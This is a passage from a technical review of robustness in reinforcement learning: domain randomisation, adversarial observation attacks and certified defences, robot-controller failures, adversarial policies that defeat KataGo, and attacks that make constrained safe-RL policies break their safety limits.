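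Pausing the arm after a runtime change raised average success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies and lowered it by 16 for OpenVLA-OFT. The gains were large even for obstacles, so part of the improvement may come from waiting until the disturbance had passed. Replaying the movements from an undisturbed run made all five policies perform worse on average.

### Changes in combination

Policies that cope with single changes can fail when changes occur together. One policy, π0.5, succeeded in 70 per cent of trials when the researchers altered the opening that an object had to fit into, and in 92.5 per cent when they changed an object's colour. Its failure rates were therefore 30 and 7.5 per cent, so if the changes did not interact, it should have succeeded in at least 62.5 per cent of trials with both changes. It succeeded in 12.5 per cent. The success rates of the other four policies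 tested fell to between 9 and 13 per cent.

These figures may overstate the effect. Policies that otherwise differ greatly all scored about 12.5 per cent, or one task in eight, so the combination may have made most of the tasks almost impossible for any policy. Another pair of results suggests a problem with how the changes combined, because an extra disturbance should not make a task much easier. π0.5 succeeded in 19.8 per cent of trials when something blocked the place where the object had to go, but in 73.8 per cent when the researchers also displaced the robot's joints.

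Other combinations of changes lowered success rates only slightly. With a resized object and a new table texture, all five policies succeeded in 74 to 83 per cent of trials. The combined tests are therefore good evidence that an engineer can't predict the effect of several changes together from the effect of each alone, but weaker evidence of how much the success rate usually falls.

### Robustness on new tasks

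To see whether policies can learn robustness, the researchers trained π0.5 further on 800 demonstrations with changes in the physical environment and 800 without. The changes came from five families, each with a static and a runtime version. The researchers then tested the model on the eight evaluation tasks with changes from the same families. This training had not included changed versions of those tasks.

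| Change | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object moved | 61.9 | 68.8 | 6.9 |
| Receiver moved | 71.0 | 73.2 | 2.1 |
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8 | 96.3 | 76.5 |
| Camera calibration | 8.1 | 20.8 | 12.7 |
| Robot state | 78.7 | 91.7 | 12.9 |

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* concludes that learned robustness carries over well to changes in robot state and in the position of the receiver (the plate, basket or other place where the object has to go), but poorly to changes in camera calibration. The final success rates support this conclusion, but the improvements from training do not. Training added only 2.1 points for moved receivers, which π0.5 already handled well, and it helped about as much with camera changes as with changes in robot state. The result for obstacles is the clearest evidence of learning.

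The experiment also tests a limited kind of transfer. The demonstrations without changes covered all 40 tasks, including the eight used for evaluation, so only the combinations of task and change were new. The kinds of change were the same in training and testing, so the result doesn't show, for example, that training with obstacles helps with a heavier object. The benchmark couldn't have tested that example because it doesn't change mass, friction, stiffness or damping.

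Training on a change can turn near-certain failure into reliable success, as it did for the drones and the simulated arm. On the drones, 10 per cent randomisation raised the reward in flight from 8 to 60. The camera result shows that including a change in training is not always enough. A shifted camera alters the relation between every image and every movement, and the 160 demonstrations per family may have been too few to relearn that relation.

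The design of the network can also make a policy for a physical arm more robust to visual changes. In *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a policy around a simulated circuit of 136 neurons from a nematode worm. They kept the circuit's connections fixed and trained only the parts that link it to the camera and the arm. The arm had to push a cup, with 20 trials per condition. The worm-based policy succeeded 18 times under normal conditions and 15 times with three lights switched off. Two standard policies trained on the same demonstrations fell from 16 successes to 8 and from 14 to 0.

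Replacing the circuit with ordinary networks removed the advantage, which suggests that the circuit was responsible for it. But the test covers only one task from one starting position, and some of the differences are small for 20 trials, such as 15 successes against 9 when the researchers moved the objects. Qian and colleagues also did not compare the circuit with a standard policy trained under randomised lighting, which an engineer would probably try first.

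## Random disturbances and deliberate attacks

The changes made in domain randomisation and the weight noise in an evolution strategy are both random. An attacker can instead choose the most harmful change. When many values can change at once, random draws almost never come close to it.

### Why random tests miss the worst case

The noise added to the simulated walker's 167,000 weights has a total length of about 8.2 but typically moves them only 0.02 in any given direction. For small changes to the weights, the change in a network's output depends only on movement along one direction, g, which is made up of the output's sensitivity to each weight. A change of length 0.02 along g therefore changes the output about as much as the noise typically does, although it is about 409 times shorter. This ratio is the square root of the number of weights, so it would be about 31,600 for a network with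 a billion weights.

Running more random tests hardly helps. Each robustness score in the 2018 Humanoid experiment used 1,000 noisy copies. Among that many, the copy that moves furthest along g typically moves about 0.065. Doubling that would take more than 20 billion copies and would still cover less than 2 per cent of the distance of 8.2 available to an adversary.

This calculation treats the output as a linear function of the weights. At a peak of the return, the slope is zero, so the damage depends on curvature instead. If the return curves equally in k directions and is flat in all others, a worst-case change can be √(167,000/k) times shorter than random noise and do the same damage. That ratio is again 409 if k is 1, but 41 if k is 100. If the return curves equally in every direction, the ratio is 1 and random tests measure the worst case accurately. Neither the linear nor the quadratic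 approximation is reliable for changes as long as 8.2. Damage also stops increasing once the robot has fallen.

The ratio also depends on how many quantities can vary. If only mass, friction and delay can change, and each stays constant during an episode, the ratio is √3, or about 1.7. Random tests are therefore much more informative about a few physical parameters than about weights. But if all three can change at each of 1,000 steps, the adversary chooses 3,000 values and the ratio rises to about 55.

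Researchers usually limit the error in each sensor reading, not the total length of the change. Suppose d readings matter equally and each may be wrong by up to ε. An adversary can make every error push the action the same way, for a total effect proportional to dε. Uniform random errors partly cancel, so their total effect is typically proportional to √(d/3) × ε. The adversary's effect is therefore larger by a factor of √(3d), which is about 7 for the 17 readings of the simulated Walker2d, 34 for the 376 readings of Humanoid, and 145 for a game image of 84 by 84 pixels.

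*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap on policies trained with ordinary PPO. Random sensor noise lowered Hopper's average return from 3,081 to 2,923. The most damaging attack tested, under the same limit on each reading, lowered it to 79. Ant, a four-legged robot, kept 99 per cent of its return under random noise, but under attack its return fell from 5,381 to −3,107. An attacker acts at every step, so each error can build on the last. These losses include that effect, which the calculation leaves out.

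### Attacks on what the controller observes

The standard model of such attacks is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It adds two things to an ordinary decision process: an adversary ν, and a set B(s) of false observations allowed in each state s. One step goes as follows:

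1. The robot is in state s.
2. The adversary picks a false observation ν(s) from B(s).
3. The policy chooses an action as if the robot were in state ν(s).
4. The physics applies that action to the true state s.

Altering a policy's observations does not change the world around it. If someone shifts a car's satellite position reading by two metres, the car steers as if it were two metres from its true position, but the wall beside it has not moved. In a robust Markov decision process, by contrast, the observation is correct and the physics changes.

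Finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary's action is to give the robot a false observation and its reward is the negative of the robot's. Finding the best policy for the robot is harder, because the adversary's best choice depends on that policy. Zhang and colleagues proved that there may be no policy that is best in every state.

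For example, a robot is in one of two rooms, A or B. The exit is on the left in A and on the right in B, and the robot gets 1 point for choosing the correct direction. The adversary can make either room look like the other. The robot's policy is defined by p, the probability that it goes left when the room looks like A, and q, the probability that it goes left when the room looks like B.

When the robot is in room A, the adversary shows it whichever room makes it less likely to go left, so the expected score is the smaller of p and q. When the robot is in room B, the adversary shows whichever room makes going left more likely, so the expected score is 1 minus the larger of p and q.

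| Policy | p | q | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the observation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always go left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always go right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The policy that would be perfect without an adversary is the worst of the four. No policy can score 1 in both rooms, so none is best in both. Every deterministic policy does worse than the coin toss in at least one room, whereas an ordinary decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy.

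This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because an engineer who knows that the robot starts in room A 70 per cent of the time can still maximise the average by always going left. The proof also covers only policies that act on the current observation alone. A robot that remembered which door it came through might tell the rooms apart despite the false image.

### Optimality and robustness in practice

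Li and colleagues consider a narrower set of attacks that excludes any false observation that would change the best action. In the example above, the adversary could no longer swap the rooms. They had shown earlier that an optimal robust policy does exist under this restriction, and that this policy is also optimal without an adversary. In principle, a controller could therefore resist these attacks without giving up any nominal performance.

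The restriction is strong for robots. Almost any change in posture requires a slightly different motor command, so with continuous actions the condition can usually hold only approximately.

Li and colleagues also found that training rarely reaches this ideal policy. They compared ordinary PPO with a version that maximises the return under the strongest adversary, and with their own method, BAR-PPO. The table gives average returns with no attack and under the most damaging attack tried.

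| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Strongest-adversary training | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 → 79 | 2,101 → 1,001 | 3,684 → 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 → 336 | 2,095 → 1,270 | 4,732 → 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 → −213 | 1,412 → 1,079 | 4,837 → 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 → −3,107 | 1,709 → 1,648 | 5,024 → 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary made all four policies far more robust but cut their undisturbed returns by 32 to 72 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute the lower returns to the adversary sharply lowering the score of every fragile policy, including those that training has to pass through to get from a poor policy to a good one. For example, a robot's first clumsy steps are easy to disrupt, so a robot that is starting to walk may score worse than one that hardly moves. In a problem with only two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies got stuck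 at a poor solution.

BAR-PPO uses a milder adversary, which picks the false observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, regardless of the effect on return. It also mixes in ordinary training. Without disturbances, its returns were higher than ordinary PPO's on two robots and at most 7 per cent lower on the others. Much of the conflict between performance and robustness therefore came from the training method. Under attack, however, Hopper still lost 64 per cent of its return.

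### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means attacking a network while it learns. The simplest way to do this with a policy is to give it false observations in some or all training steps and otherwise train as usual. Zhang and colleagues found that this can severely degrade a policy, even when it is tested without disturbances. Hopper's undisturbed return was 174 with attacks on half of the training steps and 6 with attacks on all of them, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO.

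Their alternative lets the policy learn from true observations but adds a penalty. For each state visited, an algorithm searches B(s) for the false observation that would change the action most, and the penalty grows with the size of that change. The justification is a theorem that limits how much return the strongest adversary can take away:

loss ≤ 2 · [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · R · D

R is the largest possible reward in one step, γ is the discount factor, and D is the largest difference a false observation can make to the policy's action probabilities.

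The theorem identifies D as the quantity to reduce, but the bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the return can be at most 100, while the bound multiplies D by 19,802. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10, an engineer would have to keep D below 0.0005, so that no false observation changed any action's probability by more than 0.05 percentage points.

The penalty worked much better in experiments than this suggests. On Humanoid, the strongest of five attacks cut ordinary PPO's reward from 5,271 to 884, while the reward of a policy trained with the penalty fell only from 6,624 to 6,074. The penalty helped less on Hopper, where the reward fell from 3,523 to 1,403.

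*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) takes a more direct approach, training a second network as the attacker and alternating between improving the attacker and improving the policy, much as RARL does with forces. This takes much more computation, but learned attackers find weaknesses that simpler attacks miss. In Li and colleagues' tests on Ant, ordinary PPO's return was 1,097 under the strongest attack that did not involve training an adversary and −3,107 under the strongest learned attack. A return measured under attack is therefore only an upper limit on the worst-case return.

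### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a network's output by more than a stated amount. The simplest way to get one is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x − y) from the readings x = 1 and y = 0.5, each of which may be wrong by up to 0.1. Then 2x lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and y lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. The next layer takes these ranges as its inputs. If the chosen action's lowest possible score at the final layer is above the highest possible score of every other action, no attack within the limit can change the choice.

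The ranges are usually wider than they need to be, because the method does not account for the inputs that units share. A missing certificate is therefore not evidence of a weakness. One of Zhang and colleagues' policies for the video game Pong had no certified actions, yet it kept a perfect score under the attack they used.

A valid certificate covers only one decision in one state. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) illustrate this limit in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* with an agent that has two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Small errors in the action are fatal on that route but harmless on the other, so two policies with equally stable actions can face very different dangers. A certified action can also lead to a state in which the next action is easy to attack.

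Their method therefore estimates the worst return over the whole episode. For each future state, it uses ranges like those above to find every action an attacker could provoke, takes the one with the lowest expected return, and works backwards from there. Training then favours actions with a high worst-case return. On a two-legged walker, the method achieved a 20 per cent higher return under the strongest attack than the previous best method, with about half the training data. The walker learned to lower its body, whereas the earlier method had produced one that hopped on one leg. Because a neural network estimates the worst-case return, the result is not a proof.

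The phrase "certified defence" can hide these limits. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) reports attacks on Atari agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' method that changed the chosen action while staying within the certified limit of 1/255 per pixel. A valid certificate guarantees that no change within the limit can alter the action in the state it covers, so the attacks presumably succeeded in states without one. The training method is meant to make decisions certifiable, but it does not ensure that every decision is certified.

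### From attacks to natural changes in an image

A policy that withstands every change in a set also withstands random draws from that set, because no draw can be worse than the worst member. But a policy that withstands random draws can still fail under the worst change in the set, as the PPO policies for Hopper and Ant do. Neither kind of robustness implies that a policy will withstand changes outside the set, or that it will fail under them.

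Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested how Atari agents cope with image changes that require no knowledge of the agent. The tests included changes in brightness and contrast, blurring, compression artefacts, small rotations, shifts of a pixel or two, and slight changes of perspective. The paper reports the drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (total collapse), averaged over ten runs.

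Ordinary agents were very fragile. In the game BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees caused a drop of 0.997, and shifting it by one pixel in each direction caused a drop of 0.985, both slightly larger than the 0.982 caused by an attack computed specifically for the agent. In JamesBond, changing the brightness and contrast caused a drop of 0.913, about twice the 0.451 caused by the computed attack.

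Korkmaz then compared ordinary agents with agents trained with two adversarial methods, Zhang and colleagues' and a later one called RADIAL. When the brightness setting varied between 3.1 and 20, the performance of the adversarially trained agents collapsed almost completely, while that of the ordinary agents hardly changed. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, even the smallest of these changes is about three times the one-step-per-pixel limit that Zhang and colleagues' method trains for, so the certificates did not cover any of them.

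At the fixed settings that had already ruined the ordinary agents' performance, most changes ruined the performance of all three kinds of agent, so those tests could not show an advantage for ordinary training. Blurring was an exception, and it favored Zhang and colleagues' method. In BankHeist, it lowered the performance of the agent trained with that method by 0.003, compared with 0.985 for the RADIAL agent and 0.983 for the ordinary agent.

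A possible explanation comes from Korkmaz's 2021 study, which split attacks into fine patterns, such as speckle, and broad ones, such as a gradual change of shade. The smallest successful attacks on adversarially trained agents contained more broad patterns. Adversarial training seems to have made the agents less sensitive to fine detail and more sensitive to broad changes, including changes in brightness. Blurring removes fine detail, so an agent that ignores fine detail should tolerate blurring. This explanation fits the first agent's result in BankHeist but not RADIAL's.

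*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024), a later study of the same kind of agent, found that adversarially trained agents were sensitive to a different set of directions and that their sensitivity varied more over time. Both studies suggest that adversarial training removes some weaknesses and moves others elsewhere.

### Errors in robot controllers

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues looked for the same problem on a physical robot in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021). The robot followed a person from about one metre away, using a laser scanner that measured 541 distances. One network turned each scan into one of seven movements, and another recognised gestures that switched the robot on and off.

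The researchers distinguish three kinds of error. A transient error is an isolated wrong output surrounded by correct ones. A systematic error affects every input. A conditional error affects one region of inputs, such as scans taken in narrow corridors.

They trained the movement network to guarantee that it would never choose a forward movement when an object was close in front. At the first level of strictness, an object counted as close when three neighbouring laser rays were shorter than 20 centimetres. At the second, one short ray was enough. The third also applied when the other rays were longer. They prove that such training tends to leave larger errors outside the guaranteed region than inside it and, under further assumptions, that the added errors lie near the region's edge. Forward may be the right choice there, but the network has just learned not to drive forward.

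The robot then attempted seven courses, including a narrow hallway and a route around boxes. It completed all seven with ordinary training, and five, four and none with the three levels of guarantee. At the first two levels it failed only while moving forward, as the theory predicts. The gesture network's errors were more scattered. It misread 2 gestures after ordinary training, 2 after training against attacks of one step per pixel, and 18 after training against attacks of two steps.

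Yet the network that completed every course was also the only one open to a dangerous attack, which could make it drive the robot forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The course results did not reveal this weakness. A robot can also fail a course without causing harm, for example by stopping in a hallway. The results show a loss of reliability, and whether the guarantee is worth that loss depends on how likely an attack or a very unusual scan is.

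A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested newer methods in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, training 456 models for three tasks. In one task, a network steered a simulated car from camera images after training on summer and winter drives. Most of the ordinary networks completed all 200 test runs in those seasons without leaving the road. Adversarial training made driving in autumn and at night much worse, and none of the resulting networks coped with those conditions. In summer and winter, it did less harm to larger networks and to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

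The movement network also still lost accuracy when trained with a guarantee. The largest network reached 85.2 per cent with ordinary training but 78.7 per cent with the mildest guarantee, below the minimum of 80 per cent that the earlier experiments had suggested the robot needed. Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss in ordinary accuracy still outweighed the benefit.

### Cases in which both improved

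The gesture task in the same study was an exception. A large vision transformer with ordinary training classified 85.9 per cent of new test images correctly, but only 20.8 per cent of validation images under attack. One version of adversarial training raised these figures to 88.9 and 89.7 per cent. The best small network classified more undisturbed images correctly, at 94.1 per cent, but had almost no resistance to attack.

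The successful version also disturbed the weights during training, in the direction that increases the loss, much as SAM does. Without this step, the same network trained against the same attacks reached only 47.2 per cent on new images and 58.0 per cent under attack. This is direct evidence that tolerance of weight changes can support adversarial robustness. However, the step made little difference to one of the other large networks and made a smaller one worse, so it is not reliable by itself.

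On the simulated HalfCheetah robot, BAR-PPO improved tolerance of both random sensor noise and deliberate attacks on the sensors. The policy kept 98 per cent of its return under random noise, compared with 88 per cent for ordinary PPO, and held up far better under attack. Zhang and colleagues' penalty raised Humanoid's return even without any disturbance. As described earlier, RARL trained policies against learned forces, and the robustness they gained carried over to a change in physics, a heavier torso.

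In the HalfCheetah case, the random errors came from the same set that training had covered, and an extra load acts on a robot much as an extra force does. Brightness and night driving lay outside the sets used in training. This pattern doesn't explain every result, but an engineer assessing any claim of transfer can sensibly start by asking whether the attacks used in training could have produced the new change or something close to it.

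### An opponent whose moves are all legal

In the board game Go, an opponent can only place stones and cannot falsify what a program observes or alter the rules. Go programs also play far better than any human, so weak play in general cannot explain a defeat.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that defeats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search that looks ahead through possible moves. The attack uses a second program, trained by playing repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. This program learned to let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring. KataGo incorrectly evaluates the safety of ring-shaped groups and detects the danger too late.

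The attacker won 97 per cent of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although human amateurs can beat the attacker. The attacker could still win when KataGo used up to ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

*Adversarial policies in Go* describes how, in December 2022, KataGo's developer responded to the ring attack by starting about 0.1 per cent of the program's practice games from positions where the attack was under way. The new versions beat the original attacker but lost to a retrained one. The researchers had fixed another weakness, which involved passing, with a simple patch, but they could not fix the weakness to the ring attack that way.

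Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- They attacked KataGo versions from December 2023 and May 2024, which had practised much longer on positions from known attacks.
- They trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the way convolutional networks process local patterns.

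Each defence worked against old attacks. In the nine-round experiment, for example, each defender learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95 per cent of games. The table shows how the defended programs did against new attackers trained to beat them. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with as few as 64 search steps per move.

| Defended program | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
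|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round defender | Ring, from the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round defender | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This is a new kind of attack, while the others are variants of the ring attack. The variants look much alike to a human player and are about equally easy to counter, but a defence learned against one did not reliably work against another.

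Training the attackers also took relatively little computation. The gift attacker used 6 per cent of the computation spent on training KataGo, and the separately trained attacker used less than 5 per cent of that spent on training the nine-round defender.

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4 per cent of games once the nine-round defender used 4,096 search steps per move. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, so training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so one way to make progress would be to find attacks faster.

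The transformer's defeat shows that convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program practises only against copies of itself. The copies share its blind spots, so practice rarely exposes them. In 2018, Lehman and colleagues had suggested that policies that still perform well after small changes to their weights might cope better with new opponents in self-play. None of the three defences selected for this tolerance, so the Go experiments did not test the suggestion.

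## Keeping the reward while breaking a safety limit

Most of the attacks described so far were meant to lower a policy's return, and researchers judged a defence by how much return the policy kept under attack. This is a poor test of safety when breaking a safety rule raises the return. For example, a delivery robot that exceeds the speed limit in a corridor arrives sooner, so false sensor readings that make it speed can raise its return.

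### Constrained decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second score, the safety cost, to the ordinary reward. The cost is usually 1 for each step on which the robot breaks a stated limit and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ κ

where J_r is the expected return, J_c is the expected total cost of an episode, and κ is the threshold. With κ = 5 and no discounting, the robot may break the limit on five steps per episode on average.

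An engineer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, but would have to guess its size. If the penalty is too small, speeding still pays, and if it is too large, the robot may learn to stand still. The usual solution, the Lagrangian method, adjusts the penalty λ during training:

1. Train the policy to maximise its return minus λ times its cost.
2. Raise λ if the average cost is above κ, and lower it, though never below zero, if the cost is below κ.
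3. Repeat until the policy and λ settle.

### Why the best policy has no margin

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy that respects the safety limit. By this definition, every tempting policy breaks the limit. If a problem has no tempting policies, the limit is redundant and ordinary training will find a safe policy.

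They proved that if tempting policies exist, the best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly κ. The proof shows that any policy with an expected cost below κ can be improved without exceeding the limit. Suppose κ is 5, a careful policy earns a reward of 500 at a cost of 1, and a tempting policy earns 600 at a cost of 101. If a robot tosses a weighted coin before each episode and follows the tempting policy 4 per cent of the time, its average cost is 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 101 = 5. This mixture is permitted and earns 504 on average, so the careful policy was not the best permitted policy.

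The proof requires a policy that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result throughout the episode. An ordinary policy, which acts only on its current observation, can't do this. Liu and colleagues reply that cost usually varies continuously between policies, so some ordinary policy will also have a cost of exactly κ. This shows that an ordinary policy can reach the limit, but not that this policy earns the most reward. The result also applies to an average over episodes, so a single episode may have far more violations than κ.

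### Six tasks under attack

Liu and colleagues tested constrained policies on two tasks with three simulated robots: a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant". In Run, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries, and each step adds 1 to the safety cost if the robot is outside them and 1 if it is speeding. In Circle, the robot earns reward for moving fast around a circle, but each step outside a strip narrower than the circle adds 1 to the safety cost. They trained the policies using PPO with the Lagrangian method and a cost limit of 5.

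The attacker could change each sensor reading by up to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. In one attack, the attacker chose the false readings that led to the highest estimated future cost, and in another, those that led to the highest estimated future reward. The second attack can be unsafe even though it has the same goal as ordinary training, because any policy that earns more reward than the best permitted one breaks the safety limit.

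The table gives the average return and safety cost, over five training runs with 50 episodes each.

| Task | Undisturbed | Random noise | Cost-raising attack | Reward-raising attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561, cost 0.2 | 553, cost 17 | 625, cost 184 | 625, cost 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346, cost 0 | 347, cost 21 | 340, cost 79 | 359, cost 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703, cost 1.3 | 700, cost 2.2 | 693, cost 66 | 714, cost 121 |
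| Car-Circle | 447, cost 1.3 | 404, cost 30 | 248, cost 39 | 296, cost 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707, cost 4.6 | 659, cost 14 | 153, cost 24 | 122, cost 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187, cost 4.5 | 184, cost 4.9 | 186, cost 67 | 232, cost 81 |

A Car-Run episode lasts 200 steps, so a cost of 184 means the car broke a limit on about 92 per cent of them, if it broke one limit at a time. An operator monitoring only the return would have seen it rise by 11 per cent. The reward-raising attack increased the return in four of the six tasks. In the other two, Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the return fell sharply, so an operator might have noticed.

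The theorem about the missing margin doesn't explain the Car-Run result by itself, because the undisturbed car had an average cost of 0.16, far below the limit of 5. The car was probably driving close to the speed limit, though. Its reward comes mainly from the distance it covers. If the attacked car was speeding for most of the episode and covered only 11 per cent more ground, the undisturbed car's speed must have been at least about 90 per cent of the speed limit. A car just under the speed limit has a cost of zero, so counting violations doesn't show how easily the car could be made to speed.

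This also explains why random noise was so harmful. In Car-Run, it lowered the return by 1.5 per cent but raised the cost to more than three times the limit. Errors that slow the car down don't offset errors that make it speed when the cost is calculated, whereas the two largely cancel out in the return.

The cost counts violations without measuring their severity, so the attacked car could have received the same score whether it was slightly over the speed limit or travelling at twice the limit.

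### The worst case for reward and the worst case for safety

Liu and colleagues tested an attack designed to minimise reward on four of the tasks. It cut the return by between 11 per cent in Car-Run and 64 per cent in Ant-Circle, but it also lowered the cost in three tasks and left it at zero in Drone-Run. A robot under this attack tends to slow down, which keeps it away from the safety limits. Another standard test of robustness, an attack that changes the policy's actions as much as possible, had less predictable results, with a cost of 0.04 in Car-Run and 48 in Drone-Run.

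*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) explains that a single adversary combining reward and cost can still miss safety violations. Suppose a car is merging into a lane, and the driver behind can either block it or accelerate into the gap. If the driver blocks, the car gets a reward of 2 and no safety cost. If the driver accelerates, the car gets a reward of 9 but a cost of 8, which is over the limit of 5. An adversary that minimises reward minus λ times cost chooses the smaller of 2 and 9 − 8λ. When λ is below 0.875, it blocks the car, so the violation never occurs in training.

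Ganguly and colleagues therefore penalise only the cost above the limit, at a high fixed rate, so that an adversary that can cause a serious violation will usually do so. They prove that with enough training, the average violation per episode and the average shortfall in return both shrink towards zero. But their bound on the shortfall grows exponentially with episode length, so it is of little use for long tasks.

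### Smoothness against training on cost

Zhang and colleagues penalized policies for changing their actions under false observations, and this protected the return of ordinary policies well. Liu and colleagues added the penalty to constrained training and compared it with training on data the robot collected under the cost-raising attack. The table gives each policy's return without an attack, then its safety cost under the cost-raising and reward-raising attacks.

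| Task | Smoothness penalty: return | Costs under attack | Training under attack: return | Costs under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 534 | 14, 12 | 506 | 0, 0 |
| Drone-Run | 339 | 52, 43 | 263 | 3.0, 13 |
| Ant-Run | 700 | 71, 123 | 615 | 2.2, 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 436 | 126, 94 | 270 | 1.4, 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 600 | 73, 20 | 310 | 0.9, 11 |
| Ant-Circle | 198 | 76, 82 | 122 | 1.9, 9.0 |

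The smoothness penalty kept most of the undisturbed return in every task, but it reduced violations substantially only in Car-Run and, to a lesser extent, Drone-Run. In Car-Circle, the cost-raising attack caused 126 violations with the penalty, compared with 39 without it. The penalty restricts how far a false reading can change an action, but it doesn't move the robot away from the safety limit, so a small change may still cause a violation if the robot is already at the limit.

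Training policies under an attack brought their cost under that same attack below 5 in every task. It also reduced their return without an attack by 10 per cent in Car-Run, 40 per cent in Car-Circle and 56 per cent in Drone-Circle. Zhang and colleagues had found that training on false observations can ruin a policy. Liu and colleagues reduced that risk by starting with very small errors and gradually increasing them.

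In theory, a policy that respects the limit under the strongest cost-raising attack respects it under every attack of the same size, but the attacker relies on a learned estimate of future cost and can miss the worst false reading. The reward-raising attack pushed the cost of these policies above 5 in five of the six tasks, so the attack used in training can't have been the strongest.

In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found another gap in this kind of training by testing it with errors that build up over time. The attacker may change its error only by a limited amount from one step to the next, but that amount grows. The cost stayed below 3 in two tasks with a simulated car, but reached 25 and 29 in two tasks with a ball-shaped robot, compared with 0.8 and 0 without an attack. Their own method, which estimates the worst future cost over all the actions an attacker could provoke, kept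 the cost below 4 in all four tasks. However, it did worse than Liu and colleagues' method against the simpler cost-raising attack, with a cost of 16 instead of 9 in Ball-Circle.

More random actions didn't help either. Liu and colleagues trained Car-Run policies with four different sizes of entropy bonus. Under the cost-raising attack, the policy with the largest bonus had a cost of 168, compared with 42 for the smallest. This doesn't contradict the proof that maximum-entropy training gives some robustness, because that proof is about return under altered physics, but that kind of robustness clearly fails to carry over to a safety limit here.

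### A bound on the damage from one false reading

How much harm can an attacker do by falsifying the observation in a single state? Liu and colleagues proved that the expected future cost rises by at most

2Lε · ( pC + γC/(1 − γ) )

Here ε is the largest error in the observation, and L limits how fast the policy's action probabilities can change as the observation changes. C is the highest cost of one step, γ is the discount factor, and p is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state on the next step. The proof goes as follows:

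1. An error of size ε changes the probabilities of the individual actions by at most 2Lε in total.
2. The extra cost is at most this total multiplied by the expected cost of the worst action.
3. The worst action leads to an unsafe state with probability at most p, so its expected immediate cost is at most pC.
4. The cost can't exceed C on any later step, so the discounted future cost is at most γC/(1 − γ).

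With L = 1, ε = 0.05, p = 0.1, C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1 × (0.1 + 99), or about 9.9. The highest possible discounted cost is 100, so one false reading could account for almost a tenth of that maximum.

Nearly all of the 9.9 comes from step 4, which assumes that after one wrong action the robot might break the limit on every later step. If the robot can recover, so that its expected future cost is at most 2 from any state it might reach, the bound falls to 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.99 × 2), or about 0.21. The derivation also doesn't need its factor of 2, because probability added to some actions must come from others and costs are never negative. The extra cost is therefore at most Lε times the cost of the worst action.

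The bound is even looser for an attack on the whole episode. With the same numbers, Liu and colleagues' formula allows the cost to rise by about 20,600, although the cost can never exceed 100. For the formula to guarantee a rise of no more than 1, Lε would have to be about 0.00005, a thousandth of its value here.

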